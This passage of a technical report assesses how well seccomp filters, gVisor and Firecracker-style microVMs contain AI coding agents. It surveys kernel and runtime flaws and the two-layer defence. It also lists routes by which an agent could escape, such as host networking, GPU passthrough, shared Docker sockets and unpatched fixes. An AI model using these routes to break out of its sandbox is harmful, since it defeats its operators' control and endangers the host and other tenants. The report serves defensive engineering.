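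Unlike Confine's 51, the 87 includes about 20 flaws that Docker's default filter already blocks. Another 29 are behind ioctl. The researchers also tested an extra check inside the kernel, which inspects how a program came to make a rarely used call and refuses the call if the route looks unfamiliar. This brought the average to 71 flaws blocked per program and slowed the programs by about 1%. But the check relies on analysing each program in advance, which isn't possible for programs the agent hasn't written yet.

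Other tools tighten the filter once a program has started up. *Temporal system call specialization for attack surface reduction* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) describes one for servers, which need many calls to start up but fewer to answer requests. In the paper's tests on six servers, the tool blocked 13 more kernel flaws than trimming unused library code did. Baviskar and colleagues report that SPEAKER, a similar tool for containers, removes over 50% of the available calls, but that percentage doesn't show how many flaws it blocks.

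Both tools suit software with a predictable routine. An agent may compile, install or launch something at any point in its session, so there is no time after which it is safe to tighten the filter. Filters also can't be removed, so the one used during startup has to allow every system call that the later phase will need. Jia and colleagues built a version of seccomp that tracks the current phase, and it cut the system calls available during startup by up to 55.4%.

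Baviskar and colleagues also report results from SecQuant, which measures exposure by giving more weight to the system calls that appear most often in published exploit code. Container runtimes designed for stronger isolation scored 4.2 to 7.5 times better than ordinary ones, but they did so because they use a second kernel rather than a better filter. The weighting makes SecQuant more informative than a plain count of calls, though it still doesn't count flaws.

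All of these filters leave plenty of unneeded kernel code exposed, because allowing a call exposes all the code it can run. A later version of *Confine*, tested on 27 images, also restricts the values of arguments. *SHARD* goes further and restricts which kernel code may run within each allowed call. It reports exposing 181 times less kernel code, which is probably a much larger reduction than blocking half of the calls could achieve.

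### Why a coding agent is a hard case

Confine assumes that a container runs a known set of programs. A coding agent writes new programs, so the agent's filter has to allow any system call they might reasonably need.

A seccomp filter has to allow at least the system calls that the most demanding program in the container needs. In the Confine tests, the filters blocked 184 calls for the Ubuntu image, 150 for the Node runtime, 133 for the PostgreSQL database, and only 100 for IBM's Db2 database. An agent that starts in the Ubuntu container and installs a database to test its code could soon make a call that the Ubuntu filter blocks. A filter loose enough for Db2 has to allow 226 of the 326 calls.

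Development tools need some of the more dangerous system calls. A debugger uses ptrace to inspect and control another process, and Zhan and colleagues link that call to five known flaws. According to the kernel documentation, sandboxes based on seccomp must not allow ptrace without "extreme care". Compilers start many helper processes. Package managers download files, change their ownership and run installation scripts that could do almost anything.

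Giving each tool its own filter doesn't work if the agent starts the tools from a shell, because they inherit the shell's filter and can only add restrictions to it. The shell must therefore be allowed every system call that any of the tools needs. Running the debugger in a separate container would solve this but make the agent's work more awkward.

Even a very short list of allowed system calls would leave much of the kernel exposed. "Read", for example, runs different kernel code depending on whether the program is reading from a file, a network connection or a device. An agent that downloads packages also has to create sockets to open network connections, and the same call gives access to dozens of protocols, many of them obscure. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries for 2026. Five are in networking code, and a sixth, Copy Fail,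 is in an interface that programs also reach by creating a socket.

A filter on arguments can help here. The first argument of the socket call is a plain number that identifies the protocol family, so a filter can allow ordinary internet and local connections and refuse the rest. That would block two of the obscure protocols in the tracker, rxrpc and rds, and would affect few coding projects. It wouldn't help with flaws in code that all network traffic uses.

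Bad Epoll, another bug in the tracker, affects a feature that servers use to wait on many connections at once. Attackers have already exploited the bug. Docker's default filter allows the system calls involved, and Confine could block the main one in only 48 of its 150 containers.

Nabla, a container design from IBM, probably has the lowest count on record. It uses only seven system calls because it builds most of an operating system's work into the application. Zhan and colleagues note that Nabla still relies on the host for files, memory and networking, and that every program has to be recompiled for it. An agent that installs ready-made packages therefore couldn't use it.

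### Where ordinary containers have failed

A system call filter addresses only one way out of a container. The runtime may also have flaws, and an operator may have misconfigured the container. The table shows the main recorded cases and whether Docker's default filter would have stopped them.

| Weakness | Where it was | Stopped by the default filter? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 (2019) | runc | No |
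| CVE-2024-21626 (2024) | runc | No |
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881 (November 2025) | runc | No |
| CVE-2017-5123 (2017) | Kernel, in a call for waiting on other processes | No, but Confine's filters blocked the call in 114 of 150 containers |
| Flaws that require a user namespace, such as CVE-2022-0185 and CVE-2024-1086 | Kernel | Yes, unless the container has administrator powers |
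| io_uring flaws, such as CVE-2023-2598 and CVE-2024-0582 | Kernel | Yes, now that Docker blocks io_uring |
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 (April 2026) | Kernel | No, until Docker changed the filter |
| Container started in "privileged" mode | Configuration | No, because this mode turns the filter off |

The answers for runc are inferences from where the flaws lie. Runc does part of its work on the host, outside the container's filter, and the flaws were in how it handled files and directories that a container could influence. A container can influence them using only ordinary file operations, which every working container needs.

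Fixes exist for all the runc flaws, but they haven't reached every user. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Docker's own packages include them. But Ubuntu declined to add the November 2025 fixes to the runc package in its archive because it judged the change "too intrusive". An operator who installed runc from Ubuntu's archive would still have had those flaws in May 2026, and the seccomp filter would not have protected against them.

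Privileged mode gives a container nearly all of the administrator's powers and turns off the default seccomp filter. People use it when software won't run otherwise. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona, one of the AI sandbox products they tested, always starts its containers in this mode, and that an operator can't restore the filter without changing the product's source code. An agent running in Daytona can therefore reach kernel flaws that the filter would normally block.

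### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Three similar kernel flaws from the spring of 2026 show how the barriers fared. Each lets an ordinary program change the kernel's cached copy of a file it should only be able to read. Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities* describes them as logic errors, unlike the memory errors that make up most serious flaws.

Copy Fail came first, on April 29. It is in the interface that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions and affects kernels going back to 2017. Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in networking code, followed within weeks, and then came Fragnesia, in a neighbouring part of the same code. Its discoverer used an AI security tool. UW–Madison lists patches for all three. Techzine reports that attackers have used both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, but the tracker records real attacks only for Copy Fail.

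Kernel developers patched Copy Fail without alerting the mailing list that Linux distributions rely on for advance warning, so most distributions had no update ready when the flaw became public. The discoverer of Dirty Frag then had to publish early because someone else had worked out the flaw by reading its fix. A capable agent could likewise work out a flaw from any fix that its host hasn't yet installed.

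#### Docker's two attempts

Docker's default filter allowed the type of socket that Copy Fail depends on. In version 29.4.2, Docker tried to close this gap by changing the filter to refuse that type, which it can recognise from the first argument to the socket call (Docker, 2026). But Linux also has an older call, socketcall, that bundles many network operations together and stores their arguments in memory. The filter can't read those arguments to distinguish a harmless request from a dangerous one, so Docker blocked socketcall completely.

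That broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some games and programs written in Go. In version 29.4.3, Docker allowed the older call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two security systems built into Linux. These check a request when the kernel creates the socket, after it has read the real arguments, so the rules apply whichever call the program used. The gap remains on hosts where neither system is switched on. Docker's documentation still lists the older call as blocked, which could mislead operators.

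For several days, updating Docker was the only defence for users who couldn't rebuild their kernel. Filtering is useful in such cases because an operator can block a feature within hours of learning that it is dangerous. It is less useful against an agent that finds a flaw by itself, because the operator doesn't know which feature to block.

#### SELinux without the filter

Red Hat, which sells the OpenShift container platform, tested Fragnesia on a vulnerable kernel. Sean Rickerd, who works in technical marketing there, ran the exploit in three containers with progressively weaker protection. In the first, which used the default settings, it failed almost immediately because the container couldn't create a user namespace. In the second, it ran as the container's administrator and failed again. For the third, Rickerd switched on privileged mode and turned off the system call filter. The exploit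 got further, but SELinux blocked a later step it needed.

The vendor tested only one exploit, on its own platform, and an attacker might have adapted the exploit after the first failure. The third container is still informative because SELinux blocked the exploit there even with the filter gone. SELinux enforces rules about what a process may do to particular files and objects, which a filter on raw arguments can't express.

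Accounts conflict on whether Copy Fail lets an attacker escape a container. Rickerd took full control inside an OpenShift container almost at once but couldn't escape to the host. Techzine, citing the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the flaw does allow escapes. Rickerd's failed attempt doesn't rule out damage through the file cache that all the host's containers share. If a change to that cache affects another customer's container, the attack has crossed the container boundary, even if the attacker never gets a login on the host.

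#### Which barriers held

| Barrier | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag | Fragnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's default filter | Not before 29.4.2, and only partly since 29.4.3 | No | Probably, because it blocks user namespaces |
| Custom filter | Yes, if it also blocks the older socket call | Probably, if it blocks rxrpc sockets and user namespaces | Probably, if it blocks user namespaces |
| SELinux | Yes, with the rule that Docker added | Unclear, since Red Hat did not test it | Yes, in Red Hat's test |
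| gVisor | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Yes, by design |
| MicroVM | Yes, according to one vendor | Yes, by design | Yes, by design |

"Yes" in the table means the barrier protects the host and its other tenants. An agent could still exploit the same flaws in its own microVM's kernel, but each microVM has a separate cache, so the agent would alter only its own files. The vendor in the table is E2B, which runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. The day after the disclosure, Srnka (2026) wrote in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that E2B's sandboxes were safe "by design". Srnka is E2B's head of engineering and has an interest in defending its product, but separate kernels make the claim plausible.

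gVisor sends the program's request for a socket to its substitute kernel, which should never pass it on to the host's encryption or rxrpc code. This is also an inference from the design, not a test result. If it is right, neither gVisor nor a microVM needed a new rule for any of the three flaws, and both would have protected the host during the nine years when Copy Fail was in the Linux kernel without the kernel's maintainers knowing.

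## What does intercepting system calls add?

A seccomp filter can refuse a system call, but the host kernel still carries out every call that the filter allows. Syscall interposition means catching a program's calls and handling them in another program. gVisor, the best-known current example, handles them in a substitute kernel. An attacker normally has to take over that kernel before attacking the host through a much smaller attack surface. The public record to May 2026 lists only one gVisor flaw that counts as an escape, from 2018. That is encouraging, but nearly all of the record predates models that can find hundreds of kernel flaws in ten days. Several common settings also let an agent attack the host without first taking over the substitute kernel.

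### Monitors that checked and forwarded

The simplest early tools intercepted system calls in a library. Unix programs usually make these calls through small wrapper functions, which a tool could replace with its own versions. Jain and Sekar (2000) point out in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* that this is easy and fast but unsuitable for security, because a hostile program can skip the library and execute the processor's system call instruction directly.

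Janus, a research sandbox that began in 1996, intercepted system calls as they entered the kernel. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes how it handled a program's request to open a file. A small kernel module put the program to sleep and notified a monitor, an ordinary process with a list of permitted files. The monitor fetched the path and checked it against the list. If the monitor approved, the kernel went ahead with the original call.

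This meant that two programs interpreted every request. The monitor worked out what the call would do, then the kernel worked it out again, and the answers could differ. Garfinkel groups the resulting problems into five kinds:

- **Outdated notes.** Janus recorded whether each network socket used TCP or UDP, but it overlooked a call that can change which socket a number refers to. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code, and nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later.
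- **Changes after the check.** Besides altering the path in memory, which seccomp guards against by never reading it, an attacker could move a directory so that the same path led somewhere else.
- **Indirect routes.** A program that couldn't open files could still create one by crashing, because the kernel saves a crashed program's memory to disk.
- **Incomplete rules.** Garfinkel goes through three successive rules meant to stop abuse of symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. Each one left a gap.
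- **Harmful refusals.** Some programs start with an administrator's powers and then ask the kernel to take them away. If the sandbox refuses that request, many of them carry on with full powers.

Janus didn't support multithreaded programs, because too much could change between the check on a system call and the call itself. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* later demonstrated working attacks that exploit this gap in three other interposition tools.

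### Why a full replacement works better

Garfinkel concluded that tool builders should avoid duplicating the operating system's code "at all costs", but gVisor's developers reimplemented a large part of Linux.

The advice made sense for Janus because its copy of the kernel's logic only predicted what the real kernel would do. A wrong prediction let a forbidden request through. gVisor's copy carries out the request itself, and the host kernel never receives the path that the program supplied. If gVisor interprets a path differently from Linux, the program will usually get an error or the wrong one of its own files. This inconveniences the user but doesn't give the program access to the host.

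A substitute kernel can also stop a program from changing a call's arguments after the check. Because it both checks the request and acts on it, it can copy the arguments into its own memory before using them, as real kernels do.

Garfinkel had taken a small step in this direction by proposing that programs open files through a trusted proxy process. gVisor has such a proxy for files and applies the same idea to nearly everything else a kernel does.

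### One file request through gVisor

Google released gVisor as open-source software in 2018. Its main component, the Sentry, acts as the program's kernel but runs as an ordinary process on the host. It is written in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and has its own filesystems, memory management, process table and network stack.

According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry never passes a program's call through to the host. A program therefore can't use any kernel feature that the developers haven't rewritten. The Sentry handles some calls without the host. For example, it looks up a program's process number in its own table. Other calls need a little help from the host kernel. If a program is waiting for data from another program in the sandbox, the Sentry may use the host kernel to put a thread to sleep until the data arrives.

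gVisor has two supported ways of catching calls. The default since mid-2023, according to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, is Systrap, which uses a seccomp filter to interrupt the program whenever it makes a call. The alternative uses KVM and the processor's virtualization hardware, though without imitating any devices.

Suppose the agent's script opens data.csv under Systrap:

1. The script makes the system call. The host kernel's filter catches it, and the kernel interrupts the script instead of opening anything.
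2. The Sentry takes over. It reads the path from the script's memory, follows it through its own file tree and checks the script's permissions.
3. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, the Sentry can finish the job alone. If the file is on the host, the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, a separate process with slightly more access.
4. The Gofer opens the file and hands the Sentry a descriptor, which is a reference to the open file.
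5. The Sentry gives the script a number from its own table. When the script later reads from that number, the Sentry reads the host file and copies the data across.

The Gofer opens the file only when a setting called directfs is off. When directfs is on, the Sentry opens files itself, which avoids a request to the Gofer but requires the Sentry to have more access to the host.

The Sentry also assembles network packets in its own network stack, and the host only carries the finished packets in and out. Traffic between programs in the same sandbox never reaches the host. This keeps the agent away from most of Linux's networking code, which accounts for more than half of this year's entries in UW–Madison's tracker of kernel flaws.

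#### The filter around the Sentry

The Sentry itself runs behind a seccomp filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter covered all 30 of the Sentry's threads and allowed 84 system calls. The Sentry used 41 of them while running a data-analysis script. According to gVisor's developers, the Sentry can open host files only if directfs is on, and can create host sockets only if the operator has enabled host networking.

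The seccomp filter only has to allow the system calls that gVisor's Sentry makes, so the agent can install a database or a debugger without anyone loosening the filter. This avoids the main difficulty of using seccomp with coding agents.

The other protections around the Sentry are less certain. gVisor's introduction describes the Sentry as running in an isolated user namespace, where administrator powers don't extend to the host. But in the default installation that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, the Sentry ran as the host's real administrator account, with most of that account's powers removed. They also found that gVisor discards any AppArmor or SELinux settings an operator supplies. An operator would therefore have to change gVisor's source code to protect the Sentry with SELinux, which stopped Fragnesia in Red Hat's test.

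### What an attacker has to do

The security claim is that an attacker must exploit two flaws to escape. The first is in the Sentry and gives the attacker control of that process. The second is in the host kernel, and the attacker must exploit it using only the calls that the Sentry's filter allows. The Sentry and Linux share no code, so a single bug shouldn't be enough for both steps.

gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) presents this as a principle used across Google, that a system should have two layers which "require different compromises". The developers design the second layer on the assumption that an attacker will break the first. The same post works through a real flaw in Linux's networking code. The vulnerable Linux code would have been out of reach, because the traffic involved stays inside the sandbox. If the Sentry had contained the same mistake, Go's automatic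 checks would probably have stopped the program from writing outside the memory it was allowed to use. And if those checks had failed, the attacker would have controlled only the Sentry.

Go doesn't rule out a takeover, because some of the Sentry's code has to bypass the language's checks to work directly with memory. The developers keep that code in separately labelled files so that reviewers can find it, and they ban C code from the Sentry. Go's checks also don't catch logic errors, such as a missing permission check. Such an error would usually expose only the sandbox's own files, but one in the code that talks to the Gofer could matter more.

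If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking the Sentry and a 10% chance of breaking the host kernel, it has a 1% chance of breaking both and escaping, assuming the two are independent. They probably aren't, because a model skilled enough to break the Sentry is also more likely than most to break the kernel.

The second layer raises the cost of an attack by less than it lowers the chance of success, because an attacker can look for the two flaws separately and pays only the sum of their costs. If each flaw cost the \$1,279 that OpenAI spent per Linux flaw, the pair would cost about \$2,600. The true cost is probably much higher, because Go removes the most common kind of flaw and the filter blocks access to most of the host kernel. But an attacker who has found both flaws can use them on every unpatched host with the same setup.

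Containers that share a sandbox aren't protected from each other in this way. In Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, gVisor puts a group of containers behind one Sentry. An agent that takes over the Sentry can reach the other containers in its group without attacking the host, so an operator who wants to keep agents apart needs to give each one its own sandbox.

### When one step is enough

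The claim applies to attacks through the calls that the Sentry handles. Several settings open a more direct route.

With host networking, the sandbox uses the host's network stack instead of the Sentry's, so a program can attack flaws in Linux's networking code without first controlling the Sentry. Under its reporting policy, the gVisor project treats such an attack as a Linux problem and won't assign a CVE for it.

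Graphics cards create a similar opening. A program controls a graphics card by sending commands to a driver, which runs in the host kernel. gVisor normally blocks specialised device commands, but it has an option to pass them on for Nvidia cards. If the driver has a flaw that those commands can trigger, an attacker may be able to take over the host in one step. Perot and Chen's *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (2026), a demonstration on gVisor's own blog, shows one way to limit the exposure. The demonstration runs three agents in separate sandboxes and gives the graphics cards to a fourth sandbox, which runs the language models. The agents use the models over the network, without direct access to the cards.

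An agent may not need an exploit to escape through shared files and sockets. If it can write to a folder whose contents the host later runs, it can run its own code on the host. An operator might also share the socket that controls Docker, which would let the agent start containers outside gVisor. The project's policy doesn't count this as a gVisor flaw either, since an ordinary container with that access could do it too.

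Even with none of these settings, a program has some direct contact with the host. Systrap relies on the host kernel's filter and signal code, and the KVM option relies on its virtualization code, which in both cases runs before the Sentry sees a call. The processor can also pass control to the kernel after an error or an unusual instruction. gVisor's developers mention a past flaw, POPSS, that an attacker could exploit without making any particular system call. They say gVisor offers little protection against such flaws, or against side channels, where a program learns secrets from the timing of shared hardware.

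### The public record

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted seven CVEs for gVisor up to May 20, 2026, and classified only one as an escape. Three of the seven date from 2018. The table lists the escape and the four CVEs since 2023.

| Flaw | Fixed | Made public | What an attacker could do | Reached outside the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-16359 | 2018 | 2018 | Rename files on the host | Yes |
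| CVE-2023-7258 | December 2023 | May 2024 | Crash its own sandbox | No |
| CVE-2024-10026 | October 2023 | January 2025 | Learn the machine's local address and an identifier that lasts until restart | Information only |
| CVE-2024-10603 | November 2023 | January 2025 | Predict port numbers used in network connections | Information only |
| CVE-2025-2713 | March 2024 | March 2025 | Gain access to restricted files inside its own sandbox | No |

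The escape flaw was in a filter that allowed a system call it should have blocked. An attacker would presumably have needed to take over the Sentry before using the flaw, so it was probably not enough for an escape on its own.

Severity scores are a poor guide here. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* gives CVE-2025-2713 a 7.8, the same as Copy Fail, although the gVisor flaw affects only the attacker's own sandbox. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* gives it a 6.8 under a newer version of the scoring system. The sandbox crash scored 4.8.

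Nabla Containers' *Discussing Exploitation and Priv Escalation* (2018) analyses the clearest public demonstration of an attack on gVisor, a 2018 exploit that let a program gain extra privileges inside its sandbox. The exploit defeated part of the first layer but did not affect the second. None of the seven CVEs is a demonstrated attack through both layers.

#### What the record leaves out

gVisor's policy keeps the count low. The project assigns CVEs mainly to flaws that cross the sandbox boundary and that an ordinary container wouldn't also have. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of the Sentry doesn't get one by default. Such flaws are the first half of an escape, so the CVE record can't show how often attackers could have completed that half.

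gVisor also released fixes for the four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before their CVEs appeared. Operators who update often were protected well before they knew of any problem. Those who update only in response to CVEs were exposed for up to 15 months, during which anyone, including an agent, could read the fix in the public source code. One of the fixes was incomplete, and in April 2026 the developers replaced the same kind of weak random numbers in five more places.

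#### What fuzzing adds

Syzkaller, the main fuzzer for Linux, also runs continuously against gVisor, and Google publishes the results. gVisor's developers also run it before each release and have a separate tool that tests their seccomp filters. Researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University built a fuzzer for gVisor, G-Fuzz, that reached chosen parts of the code up to 131 times faster than syzkaller.

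Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of the three most recent CVEs. Two came from academic researchers and one from an internal review. Fuzzing may still have found bugs, because the developers can fix what a fuzzer finds without assigning a CVE. Go also turns many memory errors into immediate crashes, and the policy doesn't count a crash that stops only one sandbox as a vulnerability.

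Fuzzing misses the same kinds of flaws here as in Linux. Neither the weak random numbers nor the file permissions mistake caused a crash. People found both by studying the code, which is also how a capable model would look for flaws.

#### Strength or little scrutiny?

Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, claim that gVisor provides security "empirically-equivalent" to that of virtual machines. They work on gVisor, and their claim depends on its track record.

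The record is worth taking seriously because gVisor has been public since 2018, cloud customers run hostile code in it, and it gets more continuous public fuzzing than most sandboxes. If it were easy to escape, somebody would probably have shown this by now.

But about eight years without a new escape flaw is a small sample. If such flaws became public at random, an average of one every two years and eight months would still produce a gap that long about one time in 20. The people searching also worked mostly by hand or with fuzzers. The Linux kernel had years of heavier scrutiny than gVisor, and OpenAI's agents still found 948 exploitable flaws in it. That search didn't cover gVisor. The record is therefore decent evidence that gVisor can withstand attackers with 2025's tools, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand a model like GPT-6 Cyber.

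gVisor's development process is also changing. In September 2026, Google began handing the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees much of the software that runs containers. Under the plan, developers from other companies can approve changes, and failing Google's internal tests no longer holds up a change. This may bring in more reviewers, but the next few years of code will come from a different process than the one behind gVisor's record so far.

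### What gVisor costs to run

gVisor's cost depends on how often a program makes system calls. Ordinary computation runs directly on the processor at close to full speed. Installing packages or compiling many small files involves a great many calls, and each one has to go through the Sentry.

Good recent measurements of this slowdown are hard to find. Edera, which sells a competing product, cites a 2019 study in which system calls took 2 to 11 times as long as on plain Linux. The study predates Systrap, which replaced an older and slower method, so the current slowdown is probably smaller. Edera says that Systrap improved performance, but that programs with heavy input and output still slow down the most.

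There is much better evidence on compatibility. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, describe running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent uses them to train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The engineers ran 74,379 test cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers:

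| Runtime | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 86.78% |
| gVisor before fixes | 85.18% |
| gVisor after fixes | 86.91% |

gVisor's tiny lead at the end is almost certainly noise, since some of the tests pass or fail at random. The fixes recovered about 1,290 cases. Most of the failures were concentrated in a few projects, and a single fix could often resolve hundreds of them. The averages also hide some remaining gaps. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, ordinary containers passed everything and gVisor still failed two.

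Some of the bugs would have been hard for a user to diagnose. A small difference in how gVisor reported closed connections made tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Another project failed because the Sentry lacked a system call for copying data between files. Tencent's engineers used AI agents to investigate the failures, and gVisor's maintainers accepted more than ten of the resulting fixes.

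Other failures occurred only because gVisor's slower system calls changed the timing of some build tools, which made existing bugs in them appear more often. One Android project failed frequently in gVisor, but it also failed in five out of seven runs in an ordinary container.

These results cover testing and running code without a graphics card, which is most of what a coding agent does. More unusual setups still need extra configuration. Perot and Chen had to assign network addresses by hand for one group of containers, because gVisor doesn't support Docker's usual way of letting containers find each other by name.

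Each system call the developers add improves compatibility but also puts more code in the Sentry, where an attacker could find a flaw. This makes the first step of an escape easier, but the second stays as hard as before unless the developers also widen the Sentry's filter.

Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, without special access to the hardware. An agent that broke through both layers would control the virtual machine and every other sandbox on it, but it would still have to escape that machine to get any further.

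## What does a microVM add?

gVisor protects the host with a substitute kernel written in a safer language. A microVM gives the agent a complete Linux kernel of its own and relies on the processor to keep that kernel out of the host's memory. The agent can take over its own kernel and still be confined, because only a few parts of the host handle anything the guest sends. Firecracker, the best-known monitor for microVMs, has a good record, and apparently nobody has publicly demonstrated an escape through its own code. But at least five flaws that could let a guest break into its host became public in 2026, and all five were in the host's Linux kernel.

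### How the processor confines a guest

The "micro" in microVM describes the virtual machine monitor, according to *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* (2026), a guide from Unikraft, which sells a microVM platform. Even a 10 GB copy of Ubuntu counts as a microVM if a minimal monitor launches it.

The monitor starts as an ordinary process on the host. It uses KVM to create a virtual machine, sets aside part of its own memory for the guest, copies a Linux kernel into that memory and uses KVM to start the kernel. KVM switches the processor into guest mode, where the guest kernel can manage its own programs and memory without the host's help. When the agent's script tries to open data.csv, the processor passes control directly to the guest kernel without running any host code.

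The processor confines the guest to its own memory by translating each address twice. The guest kernel controls the first translation, as any kernel does for its programs. KVM controls the second, which maps only to memory assigned to that guest. A hostile guest kernel therefore can't reach the host's memory by changing its own page tables.

The host must act when the guest uses a device. To read a block of data.csv from its imitated disk, the guest kernel writes a request into a queue in its own memory, with the position on the disk, the length, and the address where the data should go. It then notifies the disk, which causes an exit, in which the processor saves the guest's state, leaves guest mode and returns control to KVM. KVM then wakes the monitor.

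The monitor checks the request against the disk's size and the guest's memory limits, then copies the block into place. KVM signals the guest that the request is complete, and the guest continues.

A hostile guest kernel can put any values in that queue. If the monitor fails to check one, it may read or write memory it shouldn't. Most of the older virtual machine escapes come from such mistakes.

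An agent can easily take over the guest kernel, because operators often give it administrator rights inside its machine. If they don't, the agent could use a flaw like the 948 that OpenAI found.

### QEMU and Firecracker

QEMU dates from 2003 and can imitate dozens of kinds of computer, including ones with a different type of processor. Amazon released Firecracker in 2018 to run customers' code in its Lambda service, where each virtual machine needs little more than a disk and a network connection. Firecracker's developers published the figures below in 2020, and both programs have changed since.

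| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Mostly C | Rust |
| Lines of code | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Imitated devices | More than 40, including USB, graphics and sound | A disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller |
| System calls the monitor uses | Up to 270 | 24 |

The 28-to-1 ratio in code size exaggerates the difference in exposure. Much of QEMU's code emulates processors, and a guest running under KVM never uses it. Operators can also build QEMU without most of its devices, but many don't, and a guest can attack an emulated device even if nobody uses it. VENOM, a QEMU flaw from 2015, was in the floppy disk controller, which a guest could still reach after an administrator had removed the floppy drive.

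Rust prevents most memory errors, as Go does for gVisor. Programmers can switch off Rust's checks in marked sections of code, though, and Firecracker needs some of these sections to work with the guest's memory. Firecracker's developers also chose to offer the guest a disk rather than a shared folder. A request for a block is much simpler than a request for a file and gives the guest little influence over the host's filesystem code.

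The monitor needs its own sandbox, in case a guest takes it over. A helper program called the jailer puts Firecracker in a nearly empty directory, gives it a separate view of the host's processes and network, and removes its administrator powers. Firecracker then installs a seccomp filter that allows the 24 calls and checks their arguments. As with gVisor, the filter only has to suit one program, so it can be far tighter than Docker's. QEMU usually runs under an unprivileged account with SELinux or AppArmor rules, and its seccomp filter is optional.

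An agent that attacks through Firecracker therefore needs a flaw in the monitor and another in the host kernel that it can exploit through those 24 calls. This is the same two-step defence that gVisor has, but it doesn't apply to attacks on KVM or the host's networking code. Both are already part of the host kernel, so a single flaw in either can be enough.

### What the guest can still reach

Unikraft puts KVM at 200,000 to 250,000 lines of code and the whole Linux kernel at about 40 million, and concludes that a virtual machine's security depends on roughly 160 times less code than a container's. The company calls its numbers rough, and Firecracker's developers counted only 120,000 lines for KVM in 2020. A larger problem is that the 40 million lines include drivers that no container can reach, while the KVM count leaves out the monitor and the parts of the host kernel that handle the guest's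 data after the monitor does.

Network packets are the main example. The monitor passes each one to a tap device, which is a virtual network port in the host kernel. The host then filters the packet, routes it and sometimes splits it into smaller ones, using the same code that handles its own traffic. The guest wrote the packet, so it controls much of that code's input.

*Linux kernel* (Zhang, 2026), a report that an Oracle engineer sent to a security mailing list in August, describes a flaw in this area that let a guest crash the host. In Zhang's example, the host used vhost-net, which saves time by moving the handling of a guest's network requests from the monitor into the host kernel. Zhang warns that other programs using tap devices might trigger the same crash. Firecracker uses tap devices, though not vhost-net. A host crash stops every sandbox on the machine, although it doesn't let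 the guest escape.

Storage exposes less because the guest controls only the position, length and data of each read or write. The monitor issues these requests, and the host's filesystem and disk drivers carry them out.

Guests also share the processor with the host and with each other. Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, showed that a program can use traces left in the processor's caches to infer data it isn't allowed to read. Later attacks, including Foreshadow in 2018 and VMScape in 2025, crossed virtual machine boundaries. VMScape let a guest read memory from the QEMU process on many AMD and some Intel processors. Processor and kernel updates block the known attacks, usually with some loss of speed. These side channels leak data, often slowly, and don't give an agent control of anything, but a stolen key may be all it needs. Neither seccomp nor gVisor removes the problem.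 An operator can reduce it by never letting two guests use one processor core at once, or remove most of it by giving the agent its own physical machine.

### The escape record

The table lists well-known flaws by component. It isn't complete, particularly for QEMU, which has had many more.

| Component | Flaw | Made public | What a guest could do | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU: floppy controller | VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) | May 2015 | Run code in the QEMU process | Yes |
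| QEMU: Cirrus graphics card | CVE-2017-2620 | February 2017 | Possibly run code in QEMU | Yes |
| QEMU: USB | CVE-2020-14364 | August 2020 | Possibly run code in QEMU | Yes |
| Network helper library (SLiRP) | CVE-2019-14378 | July 2019 | Possibly run code in QEMU | Yes |
| Network helper library (SLiRP) | CVE-2020-8608 | February 2020 | Possibly run code in QEMU | Yes |
| Firecracker: vsock device | CVE-2019-18960 | December 2019 | Crash Firecracker, or possibly run code in it | Yes |
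| Host kernel: vhost-net | CVE-2019-14835 | September 2019 | Crash the host, or possibly control it | Yes |
| KVM on AMD | CVE-2021-29657 | June 2021 | Control the host | Yes |
| KVM on Arm | ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | June 2026 | Control the host | Yes |
| KVM on Intel and AMD | Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | July 2026 | Control the host | Yes |
| KVM with AMD SEV-SNP | CVE-2026-53360 | July 2026 | Possibly control the host | Yes |
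| KVM on Intel and AMD | Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | 2026 | Control the host | Yes |
| Host kernel: networking | PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | October 2026 | Control the host, in a laboratory | Partly |

"Fixed" means that a fix exists. The kernel flaws meet this definition because the kernel project issues a CVE when it identifies a fix. Operators still have to install the fix, and a new host kernel usually means restarting the machine and every guest on it.

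Most of the entries up to 2020 are in QEMU's devices or in SLiRP, a library that QEMU can use to connect a guest to the network without administrator rights. Baviskar and colleagues also list memory errors in QEMU's emulated NE2000, a network card from the 1980s. Firecracker has none of these devices and doesn't use SLiRP, so none of those flaws affected it, which is the strongest evidence that removing devices works.

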